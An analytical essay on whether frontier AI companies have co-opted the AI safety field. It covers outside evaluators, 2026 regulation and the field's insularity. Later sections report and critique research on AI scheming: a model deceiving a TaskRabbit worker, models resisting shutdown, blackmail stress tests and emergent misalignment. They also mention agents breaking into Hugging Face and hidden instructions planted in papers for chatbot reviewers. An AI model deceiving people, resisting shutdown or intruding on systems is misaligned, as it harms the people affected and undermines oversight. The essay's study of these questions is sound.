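A rule that admitted companies because of their founders' ties to the field would have admitted both Mechanize and Goodfire. It would have been plainly wrong about Mechanize, whose founders had publicly rejected the standard arguments for AI risk. Those statements were much better evidence of what they would do next than their employer or its donors. Ties are not much help in judging Goodfire either. Its researchers come from the same laboratories as many of its critics, and some of the people who defend its research have done similar work, but their backgrounds don't show whether a probe will keep working.

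Funding terms could have settled part of the argument over Mechanize, but no one wrote any. However, a sceptic who might have improved Epoch's forecasts could refuse a job that came with a two-year ban on starting a company, so a donor would need to keep the restriction short and specific. Goodfire has investors, who presumably expect a return, and the main protection against misuse of its tools is McGrath's public statement about when he would endorse them. Nothing suggests that he is insincere, but if a frontier lab bought Goodfire, the new owner could ignore his statement.

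Judged by its effects, Mechanize does capabilities work, because a product that makes AI agents better at every office job is capabilities work no matter who sells it. It is not yet clear whether Goodfire's method makes models safer or makes dangerous ones harder to detect. To find out, researchers would have to use one tool to train a fault out of a model, then have an outside team look for that fault with other tools. A donor or a university could pay for that experiment on an open model like Ai2's, with Goodfire's help, and still object if Goodfire sold the method to a frontier lab before the results were known.

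## Has AI safety been co-opted by the companies it set out to restrain?

Co-optation happens when an institution absorbs its challengers' people, language or methods in a way that weakens the challenge. It differs from exaggerating safety work, which misleads people about the company, because it affects the people who might have objected. It can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, describe challengers who start working with a powerful institution, gain no new advantages from it, and lose their credibility as independent critics.

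If frontier labs have co-opted AI safety, the field is badly placed to judge commercial newcomers, because its idea of safety work comes partly from the labs. Most of the argument is about outside evaluators, organisations that test for dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI models that others developed, because their work comes closest to restraining the companies.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

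The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company that the US Congress approved in 1933. As the political scientist Markus Holdo recounts in *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism*, the authority wanted to build hydroelectric plants on the Tennessee River and bring electricity to the rural South. Southern farm organisations, which defended racial segregation partly by resisting large federal projects of any kind, could have caused it a lot of trouble.

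The government gave these organisations a part in planning and carrying out the project, and presented this as grassroots democracy. The people most likely to lead the resistance now had a stake in defending the project. In Selznick's words, they shared "the responsibility for power rather than power itself".

The government did this before the farm organisations had mounted any serious opposition, so co-optation can happen without a fight. It also isn't always regrettable. The South needed electricity, and few people today would wish that the defenders of segregation had been harder to win over. Saying that a company has co-opted its critics describes what happened to their challenge but leaves open whether it deserved to succeed.

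Outsiders can also change the organisation that lets them in. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested a version of this point on five years of performance data from 500 organisations and concluded that the partners in an organisation's network can push it to favour its better-off clients. For a public body that tests AI models, those clients would presumably be the largest labs, which have the staff to answer its questions and the models it most wants to see.

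### Acceptance without gains

William Gamson defined co-optation more exactly in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American groups that challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945. As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained anything. The answers give four possible outcomes.

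| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

If an employer recognizes a trade union and raises wages, the union has received a full response. If the employer raises wages but still refuses to talk to the union, it has pre-empted the union. If the employer gives the union a seat on a committee but doesn't raise wages, it has co-opted the union.

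Gamson put only five of the 53 groups in that last category, which Holdo takes as a sign that co-optation is rarer than activists fear. But a group that never won acceptance cannot be co-opted in this sense, so the rate among accepted groups must be higher than five in 53. METR and Apollo Research are already in the top row of the table, since frontier labs invite them in and publicise their work, but it is not yet settled whether the public has gained anything from this.

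Gamson also found that successful groups tended to make a single demand, be centralised and avoid splits. Radical tactics, including violence, were associated with success, although other research found that violence hurt strikers in the United States and Italy. Other sociologists reanalysed Gamson's data with better statistics and found that groups did better if they didn't try to displace their opponents. That finding would favour an evaluator who wants to test frontier models over a campaigner who wants to stop companies from building them, but the result on radical tactics would favour the campaigner.

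In the most damaging reanalysis, Jack Goldstone found that organisation and tactics made no difference to success, while broad national crises mattered a great deal. Gamson disputed this, and the argument went on for years. The data covered 53 groups, many of them trade unions, and could hardly settle it. But if Goldstone was right, evaluators and campaigners should expect little from AI companies until something goes badly wrong, and should have their demands ready for when it does.

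### Courts and coffee

Gamson recorded how each challenge ended. Coy and Hedeen, in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), were more interested in how a movement reaches its outcome. They studied community mediation, which began in the United States in the late 1970s as an alternative to the courts. Its supporters thought formal justice was slow, expensive and unresponsive. They wanted trained volunteers to help neighbours settle their own disputes, and hoped this would give communities some power.

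Over the next 25 years, the movement became increasingly institutionalised and the court system co-opted it to varying degrees. Coy and Hedeen divide this process into four stages, each with several steps, and describe the dilemmas that mediators faced. Thinking in stages helps because each step can look sensible to the person who takes it.

AI companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most of the people using it lost interest in the problem it was supposed to lead to. A mediation centre with too few cases could change in a similar way. A judge offers to send it some, which is good for the centre and the people involved. The court then offers money and asks for a record of how many cases settle and how quickly. The centre hires a manager who knows how courts work. A few years later, it handles small claims cheaply for the court and has stopped training residents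 because nobody pays for that. The mediators still use the same techniques, perhaps very well, but the centre no longer offers an alternative to the courts.

Fair trade is a closer comparison for a field that wants to certify companies, because the movement's main tool was a standard. Its label shows shoppers that a product meets rules meant to give small farmers and workers a better deal. Jaffee (2012), who interviewed people across the movement, describes its growing relationship with multinational coffee companies, particularly Starbucks and Nestlé. He thinks fair trade has partly succeeded in making markets answer to social and moral obligations. But he argues that companies have also co-opted the movement, and that they co-opt movements of this kind mostly by weakening their standards.

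A movement that relies on a label needs large buyers, since a label on a few bags of coffee doesn't help many farmers. Large buyers can therefore ask for easier rules. If the certifier refuses, they may switch to another one or start their own. The rules can change while the label stays the same, and most shoppers will not notice.

Some of the fair trade movement's own companies noticed. Equal Exchange, the oldest fair trade coffee company in the United States, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the chief executive of Green Mountain, the world's largest buyer of fair trade coffee. According to The Nation's *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee*, the advertisement congratulated Green Mountain on its past deeds and urged it to stop supporting the certifier Fair Trade USA. Equal Exchange was concerned about competitors as well as farmers, so the advertisement was also boundary-work.

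Someone who studied fair trade for lessons about AI safety concluded that working with mainstream companies changed what people bought much faster than building separate supply chains did. It also lowered standards, and flexible rules were probably the easiest to weaken. This person advised keeping the number of competing certificates small and restricting the companies' say in the rules, but still guessed that AI labs had to be involved in decisions about safety and that shutting them out entirely would backfire.

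### Cooperation on conditions

Holdo thinks powerful institutions sometimes have good reason not to co-opt their critics, even when they could. An institution that people distrust may need someone credible to vouch for it, and a critic loses credibility once visibly absorbed. The institution then does better to keep the critic independent, an arrangement Holdo calls conditional cooperation.

His main example is Martin Luther King's relationship with President Lyndon Johnson. Johnson had opposed every civil rights bill until 1957, but he signed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and won 94% of the black vote that year. King pointed out that fewer than 40% of black residents were registered to vote in the five Southern states Johnson had lost. Johnson wanted a voting rights law too, though not yet. In January 1965 he urged King to find the most ridiculous example of discrimination against black voters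 and publicise it. King was about to start the Selma marches for that purpose but didn't tell him, because Johnson disliked street protests.

John Lewis, one of the leaders of the Selma campaign, remembered President Johnson's message as "make me do it". Johnson could use the pressure only if it was real. King kept his own following and later used his standing to oppose Johnson over the Vietnam War.

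Holdo found a less dramatic version in the Argentine city of Rosario. After the financial crisis of 2001, when protesters forced the national president to resign, the city government let residents help decide how to spend part of its budget. The government needed local activists to make the arrangement respectable, which they could do only while their neighbours believed they were working with it on the neighbourhood's behalf. *Reasons of Power* likewise partly attributes the city's restraint to this crisis of legitimacy. It acknowledges that other studies have often found governments co-opting participants in such schemes, so Rosario may be the exception.

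An AI company is in a similar position to the city of Rosario. An evaluation reassures the public only if people think the evaluator would have reported bad news, so the company has a selfish reason not to interfere. But the company only needs the evaluator to look independent, and it can often achieve that without giving the evaluator actual independence. Residents of Rosario could see whether the city had built the drains their representatives asked for, whereas hardly anyone outside a lab can see which of an evaluator's requests went unmet.

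### A fossil fuel community

Holdo's cases all involve an institution and a challenger, but it is debatable whether AI safety was ever a challenger. In an August 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, which also appeared on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander made fun of the field's closeness to AI companies. He imagined oil companies and environmentalists as one "fossil fuel community", with Exxon and Shell working on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

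Alexander wrote that two of the biggest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest capabilities companies. He thought it was strange to help these companies if, as many people in the field believed, unaligned AI could end the world, nobody knew how to align it, and the best hope was to delay it until somebody did.

The case for confrontation follows from those beliefs. Alexander suggested that people might glare a little at friends who took capabilities jobs, and might campaign for regulation. Even unwise rules could satisfy someone who wants delay, since Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops and America's on nuclear power had more or less stopped both industries. Alexander ruled out anything violent or illegal because it would be the quickest way to lose all support.

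But building AI and making it safe may be complementary, like building aircraft and keeping them from crashing. Alexander found this superficially plausible. The comparison with oil also fails on this point, because an environmentalist can put up a wind farm without Exxon's help, while a method for controlling frontier models is useless until a frontier lab adopts it. Opponents of confrontation feared that with open hostility, safety researchers would lose their influence at the labs that listened to them, and perhaps help companies that didn't listen take the lead.

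Friendly relations have offered less protection than this argument assumed. A co-founder of OpenAI led its Superalignment team, and the company publicly promised it computing power, but the team lasted less than a year. But the comparison also shows why "co-opted" is the wrong word for much of the field, since it implies that people first challenged the companies. Many of the field's members joined DeepMind and OpenAI willingly and early, and its largest donor helped to fund OpenAI. They wanted to influence companies from the inside, though that plan may have failed.

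### Recognising it from outside

The accusation makes most sense against organisations that say they are independent of the companies. The historical cases suggest several signs to look for, though each also has an innocent explanation.

An institution that absorbs a movement usually takes over its language. The American government talked about grassroots democracy, and coffee companies talk about fairness. Shared language doesn't prove co-option, though, because a successful movement also gets powerful people to use its words. It helps to check whether the words still refer to the same thing. OpenAI's promise of computing power fails this check because its stated purpose later changed from "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety".

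It is easy to see when leaders move from one organization to another, but hard to tell what the move means. Farm leaders in the Tennessee Valley helped run the project they might have opposed, whereas Martin Luther King never worked for President Johnson. However, people who move from a company to its inspector may know where to look for problems, so what they do after the move is better evidence of co-option than the move itself.

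Dependence is more serious. King could march whether or not Johnson approved, while the mediation centre described above couldn't survive without the court's money. A group that would have to close if its partner withdrew can't credibly threaten to leave, and its partner presumably knows this. For an evaluator, access to models may matter more than money, since a donor can replace lost income but only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

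Softened demands come closest to co-optation itself. Finding them requires comparing a group's current demands with its earlier ones. A group whose demands have always been modest may have chosen a poor strategy, but it hasn't softened them. Demands can also soften because people change their minds for good reasons, as the director of Epoch AI says he did about AI risk.

In the worst cases, a co-opted group defends its partner against its own former allies. Holdo gives the example of Tamarod, an Egyptian youth movement that grew out of the 2011 protests. It turned against the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and supported the 2013 military coup led by General al-Sisi. When al-Sisi banned the April 6 Youth Movement, which had helped to organise the 2011 protests, and imprisoned its leaders, Tamarod publicly approved. It then lost all credibility as a voice for democracy. By the same standard,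 an evaluator that risks its access to a lab by publicly criticising it has given good evidence of independence.

### The case against the evaluators

In March 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued that evaluators do more harm than good. The adviser made a three-part argument against METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

The first was that evaluation only makes sense if somebody has to act on the results. Apollo's published account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action on worrying results. The critic replied that no such regulations existed, and knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. On this view, evaluators depend on other people to pass the laws that would make their work useful, while attracting money and talent that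 could have gone into passing those laws.

The second part concerned the burden of proof. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, when the most dangerous systems will arrive and how to make them safe. The critic thought that a company facing such uncertainty should have to prove that its research will not kill everyone. Evaluators instead assume that the company may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. They can't show that a model is safe, and the UK institute says it doesn't try to.

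A made-up calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, that testers catch 60% of the dangerous ones, and that they never raise a false alarm. The chance that a model which passes is still dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%.

The test has usefully cut the risk of disaster by more than half, to 4%. That is still far too high if the company must prove the model is safe, but if the public must prove it is dangerous, the company can release it and cite the passed test.

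The critic's third point was that the evaluators are not independent. Companies decide whether and when evaluators get access, and what they may say afterwards. Beth Barnes of METR had said in an interview that she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as meaningful oversight. Some of that work was under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had no formal authority to tell anyone if it found something worrying. The critic also reported that unnamed insiders felt unable to speak against AI companies in public for fear of losing access.

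These are the main facts behind the charge, as they stood in March 2026:

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff links to labs | Founder worked at DeepMind and OpenAI | Some staff came from OpenAI; one left for Google DeepMind | Technology chief led OpenAI's governance team; chief scientist led teams at frontier labs |
| Money | Donors | Initially Open Philanthropy | Taxpayers |
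| Search results for "extinction" on its website | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's mission statement refers to catastrophic risks and global catastrophe, which is not reassuring language, and the critic did not show that any of the three organisations used to demand a ban and then stopped. The UK institute belongs to a government and was never likely to campaign for a ban. The row does suggest that these organisations describe the danger in terms a company can accept. The critic also listed two Apollo co-founders who had left for Goodfire, and old friendships between officials and lab leaders.

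One reader raised a different objection, that evaluators like to think of themselves as neutral people who explain facts and upset nobody. A politician who hears from them that this year's model can't yet help a terrorist may conclude there is no hurry, and may later wish somebody had pushed harder.

### The replies

Several readers objected that regulations do exist, citing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and laws in Texas and South Korea. One thought evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed and taken seriously. The code of practice for the EU's act calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks.

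The claim that no regulation exists was therefore too strong in March, and it has become weaker since. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. To use those powers, the Commission needs tests and people who know how to run them. The critic's underlying point still holds where a law requires an evaluation but attaches no consequence to a bad result.

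A defender of evaluations pointed out that in countries such as Britain and the United States, the burden of proof falls on those who want a product regulated. American drug companies could once sell more or less what they liked. Congress did not make them prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and earlier laws had by then created a regulator that could enforce the new rule. The defender thought evaluators were laying similar groundwork for AI, and would have been sympathetic to a pause but did not expect one.

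The critic and the defender could both be right, because the critic was describing what the law ought to be and the defender was describing what it is. Evaluators can help shift the burden if they publish evidence of danger. The drug comparison is less comforting than the defender intended, since the rules came after the disaster.

Another reply was that somebody has to build the institutions first. Legislators find it easier to require outside testing when competent testers already exist, because the law then only has to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. Creating a powerful agency and letting it work out the technical details later takes more political will and may produce a lot of paperwork and not much safety. This reply seems right to me, but it only justifies having evaluators, and part of the critic's complaint was how many of the field's resources they absorb.

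The charge about staff drew the sharpest disagreement. One reader said that financial regulators also hire from the banks they supervise, because few other people understand the business. Few people outside the AI companies understand frontier models either, as METR's trouble in hiring suggests. The reader wanted critics to judge evaluators by their decisions, and thought that listing their former employers encouraged guilt by association.

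The critic answered that companies and evaluators leave a great deal unpublished, so outsiders have to rely on what they can see, and careers are harder to fake than mission statements. That is reasonable, but people's careers are still weak evidence about any particular test result. A third reader suggested, more practically, that the world would benefit from a competent evaluator with no social connection to the labs.

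The replies to this charge did least to address evaluators' dependence on companies for access. The terms of Apollo's embedded assessment at OpenAI protect unflattering findings, which is much better than forbidding an evaluator to raise the alarm. This reduces the problem, but OpenAI still decides whether to invite Apollo back.

Apollo does have bargaining power. If it stopped working with OpenAI and publicly explained why, OpenAI would lose the credibility it had hoped to gain, much as Johnson would have lost something if King had denounced him before the voting rights bill passed. The threat works only if the public would care and OpenAI couldn't quickly find a more agreeable replacement.

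### Who writes the rules in 2026?

By September 2026, the AI companies themselves were asking for outside scrutiny. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives to require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted these evaluators to have "employee-like access" so they could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments.

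In Gamson's terms, a legal right of access would be a large new advantage. It would remove the dependence that the evaluators' critic complained about, because a lab could no longer punish an unwelcome report by withdrawing access. Companies that had co-opted their evaluators would have little reason to support it, unless they expected something worse or hoped to shape the details.

The timing only partly fits Goldstone's view of crises. Alarm about AI safety had risen sharply that month, but talks about a standards body had begun earlier, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in a July essay. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a government agency. It can fine brokers and expel them from the business. An AI body without similar powers would not resemble it much.

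As the example of fair trade suggests, the companies that most need to pass the tests would help write them, and could make them a little easier each time a model risked failing. Elon Musk proposed that companies, including several Chinese ones, test one another's models. Rivals would at least have a motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn whatever they could about a competitor's model.

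Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted agreed measures of risk, a way to tell the right people about failed tests, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. She warned that without these, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise", and pointed to finance and aviation, where outside assessments had repeatedly fallen short. Her argument is close to the critic's first one, although she considers evaluators a critical part of the answer.

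Congress had passed none of this by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act that would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Without fixed standards, the regulator would have to argue each case, probably against a company that knew far more about the model.

Anthropic's proposal was weaker. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would have written into law the burden of proof that the evaluators' critic objected to. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, so a company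 unhappy with its evaluator might have looked for another, as a coffee company can with certifiers.

Anthropic employs many people from the AI safety field, and its bill would have made outside oversight less burdensome for the company. That is some evidence of co-optation, at least of the people who work there, though a company may also ask for less than it wants because it thinks Congress will pass nothing stronger. Safety advocates outside the company called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic then said it would rewrite the wording that would have overridden some state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

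The advocates could object because they could read the bill without Anthropic's permission. Funding may constrain them more than access does, since much of the field's new money depends on shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor who holds such shares can influence an organisation that hopes for a grant without asking for anything in return. The UK AI Security Institute has public money but still needs access to the companies' models.

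## What does a closed field lose?

Admitting fewer outsiders can protect a field from company influence, but it can also make the field insular, meaning that members recruit, fund, cite and debate mainly within their own circle. AI safety already restricts entry to some extent, since grantmakers headhunt founders and the Alignment Forum makes newcomers earn the trust of existing members. Members of an insular field can miss mistakes that an outsider would notice, ignore methods they never learned, and turn away people who could have helped.

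Some insiders agree that the field is too closed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey from about 2024 that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes. Their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular".

### Safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers are the field's closest neighbours, and much of their work on present-day harms would count as AI safety under the Safety Conception. Many of them think that worrying about human extinction takes money and attention away from people who are suffering now. Some engineers find it hard to turn calls for justice or inclusion into changes to a model.

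In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 terms typical of safety or ethics research, and used a language model to discard papers that weren't mainly about either. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that used only safety terms as safety, those that used only ethics terms as ethics, and those that used both as mixed. They then labeled each author based on the papers that author had written.

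Roytburg and Miller then linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these collaborations, 83.1% stayed within either safety or ethics. If the same people had paired up at random, about half would have.

The divide is probably real, but 83.1% overstates it. Two people who have only ever written with each other always get the same label, because the label comes from their shared papers. The figure also seems to leave out many of the people who cross the divide. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their own group. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, these percentages imply about 36 across the divide and 77 between two ethics researchers, and

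(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%.

That leaves no room for collaborations with mixed authors, who made up 51% of authors with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller must have dropped these mixed authors from the calculation or assigned each one to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors joining a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Their headline version of this finding, that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the two groups, mistakenly refers to papers rather than authors. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everybody in this network, whatever they work on, so the finding provides little information about safety and ethics in particular.

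Chain lengths are better evidence of a gap. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

A co-authorship network can show that two groups mostly work apart, but not that either keeps the other out. It doesn't record who asked to collaborate and was refused, or who never wanted to. This one also omits preprints, which many safety researchers rely on, and the 78% of authors with a single paper, who presumably include most newcomers. A startup that applied for a grant and didn't get it would not appear in the network.

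### Research on people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. They asked what value these researchers see in human research and what stops them from doing it. Human research means collecting data directly from people through interviews, surveys or experiments. A benchmark that examines only a chatbot's answers can miss harm to its users, such as becoming dependent on it.

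Researchers have made this kind of mistake before. They spent years building tools that explain an AI system's decisions, assuming that explanations would help people use the system well. Experiments later found that explanations could make people rely on it too much.

In every discipline, respondents wanted more research involving people than they were doing. For a serious present-day risk, even technical researchers rated methods that involve people as more useful than automated ones, by 0.42 points. The difference was 0.74 points among sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines.

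The biggest barriers were practical. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. They rated career worries only 0.9. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had designed a $300,000 study of people using AI, then lost the grant that would have paid for it.

A few interviewees described something closer to exclusion. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided human studies because colleagues might think "I am just here because I'm a woman".

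Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and 71% of their respondents were academics. People who agreed to an interview probably liked human research already. The survey may therefore overstate demand for it and understate scepticism in the rest of the field.

Companies could contribute a lot here, because they have data from millions of users, while a university has to pay for each participant. Interviewees wanted access to that data but didn't trust the companies to interpret it. One said the labs have business reasons to make their models look "extremely robust". Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could arrange for academics to use company data under independent ethical review.

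### A small world

People in AI safety often have close personal ties to one another and to the field's funders. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, the US government's head of AI safety testing, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. It would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco area without several close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. Transformer's sources mostly thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. Academics in other fields marry each other too, but a physicist who falls out with one funder's spouse can usually apply elsewhere, which is harder in AI safety because funding is concentrated.

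The clearest example of wasted effort comes from interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing, who study how computers handle text, told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. A trainee could lose a year repeating work this way. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, and the researchers complaining have their own field to protect, as Edinburgh's anatomists did.

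David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at mainstream conferences. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Only the first answer is directly about insularity, though someone who talked to outsiders would probably have learned how to write for them.

Readers of Transformer thought much of this was out of date. One pointed out that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference, and that the UK AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to draw in traditional academics. Another noted that BlueDot Impact advertises its courses on LinkedIn. The count of conference papers from 2026 supports them, since more than four fifths of the safety papers had no visible link to the established field. AI safety research is now fairly open, but the donors,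 non-profits and training programmes are much less so, and they control most of what a new organisation needs.

### Talking apes and scheming models

The most serious charge against the field is that its closeness has led researchers to believe weak evidence. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make this argument in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) about research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

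The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Herb Terrace of Columbia University hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa as an interpreter. He documented every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and when he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" consisted of 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange. After Terrace published, funding for ape-language research collapsed.

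Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. In one story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model posed as a blind person to get a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Many experiments also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which could just mean that models follow instructions. In others, a model received conflicting instructions about whether to shut itself down and sometimes carried on. A model would also waver if it received conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, so this behavior alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

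Summerfield and colleagues link these faults to insularity. Most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that already expected very powerful AI soon. As far as Summerfield's team could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, but defended some experiments without controls. An artificial scenario with no comparison is nearly worthless for measuring how often models blackmail people, but it can refute a developer's claim that its model always follows the rules, because a single counterexample is enough, however contrived. The best-known blackmail experiment was a stress test of this kind, and the researchers who ran it had said so prominently. The researcher also defended words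 such as "pretend", because even if a chatbot is only playing a character, users deal with that character, so its apparent goals matter.

This is a good defence of the experiments, but it is less helpful when journalists and other researchers later cite a stress test as if it measured ordinary behaviour.

Later work suggests the problem persists. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves more widely. When they scored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and design, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of 5% in a study without such a control would therefore be very little evidence of emergent misalignment.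 Gupta and colleagues want the evidence to match the claim, and say they aren't proposing a gate.

It isn't obvious that more outsiders would have prevented these mistakes. Terrace was an insider who had hoped for the opposite result. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, and a colleague traced much of the models' reported resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* comes from a government institute that hires from frontier labs. These critics all had better measurements and the freedom to publish a disappointing result. Outsiders are more likely to have that freedom because they have fewer friends to embarrass, but insiders can have it too.

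### In defence of closure

Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison doesn't account for speed. Chimpanzees don't become much more capable every few months, and a study with every possible control might appear too late to be useful. They still think the field puts too much weight on speed. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a field that had refused to worry about agents until the experiments were perfect would have been less prepared, even though the break-in doesn't make the earlier experiments any better. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) takes a sensible middle course, accepting many of the criticisms and looking for incidents in real use.

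Trust is useful too. People who know one another can share half-finished results, admit failures and discuss methods that would be dangerous if misused. They talk less freely if a listener might soon leave to start a competitor, and this was the strongest complaint against Mechanize.

Experienced insiders may also be better than academic reviewers at spotting misleading claims. Conference reviewers mainly check whether a method works and is new. A company could pass that test with a sound paper on making chatbots follow instructions, and its claim that the method makes AI safer might get no scrutiny. An insider who has watched the same argument fail for ten years is more likely to object to that claim.

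Peer review in computer science is also hard, obligatory and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly hand the work to ChatGPT. ICML, a leading conference, has condemned this and has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win a favourable review from a chatbot. The Innsbruck experiment with a Nobel laureate's name showed that human reviewers have weaknesses too.

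Even so, a tired outside reviewer is sometimes better than a friendly colleague. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. An outside reviewer has no reason to apply that double standard. Much of the public's trust in scientists also comes from their slow procedures, and safety researchers who skip those procedures can't expect the same trust. They could also earn it outside journals. Navaie's code of research norms, for example, would have independent teams try to break important results.

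One reader of Transformer's article called insularity necessary for excellence, citing Newton and von Neumann. But any competent mathematician could check von Neumann's proofs without knowing him.

### Does closure keep companies out?

Companies are already part of the field, so the evidence is poor for the assumption above that closing it gives better protection from commercial influence.

*What holds AI safety together?*, by two social science doctoral students, maps the 1,815 people who wrote 200 prominent safety papers. Over 95% of them belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60% of those who most often linked other authors together. Most of the group had changed jobs in mid-career, often between universities and industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central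 to the network than the elite universities.

The students chose the papers by hand, partly from LessWrong and expert reading lists, so they mapped the field as insiders see it. Commenters wanted a much larger sample. One suggested that universities might look so central partly because non-profit fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students replied that fellows might also list their graduate programme as their affiliation. Still, the people who connect this network often also carry ideas and loyalties between companies and everyone else.

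In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Pollard cites a rough estimate that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. Non-profits with existing ties to Anthropic's employees are well placed to receive some of this money.

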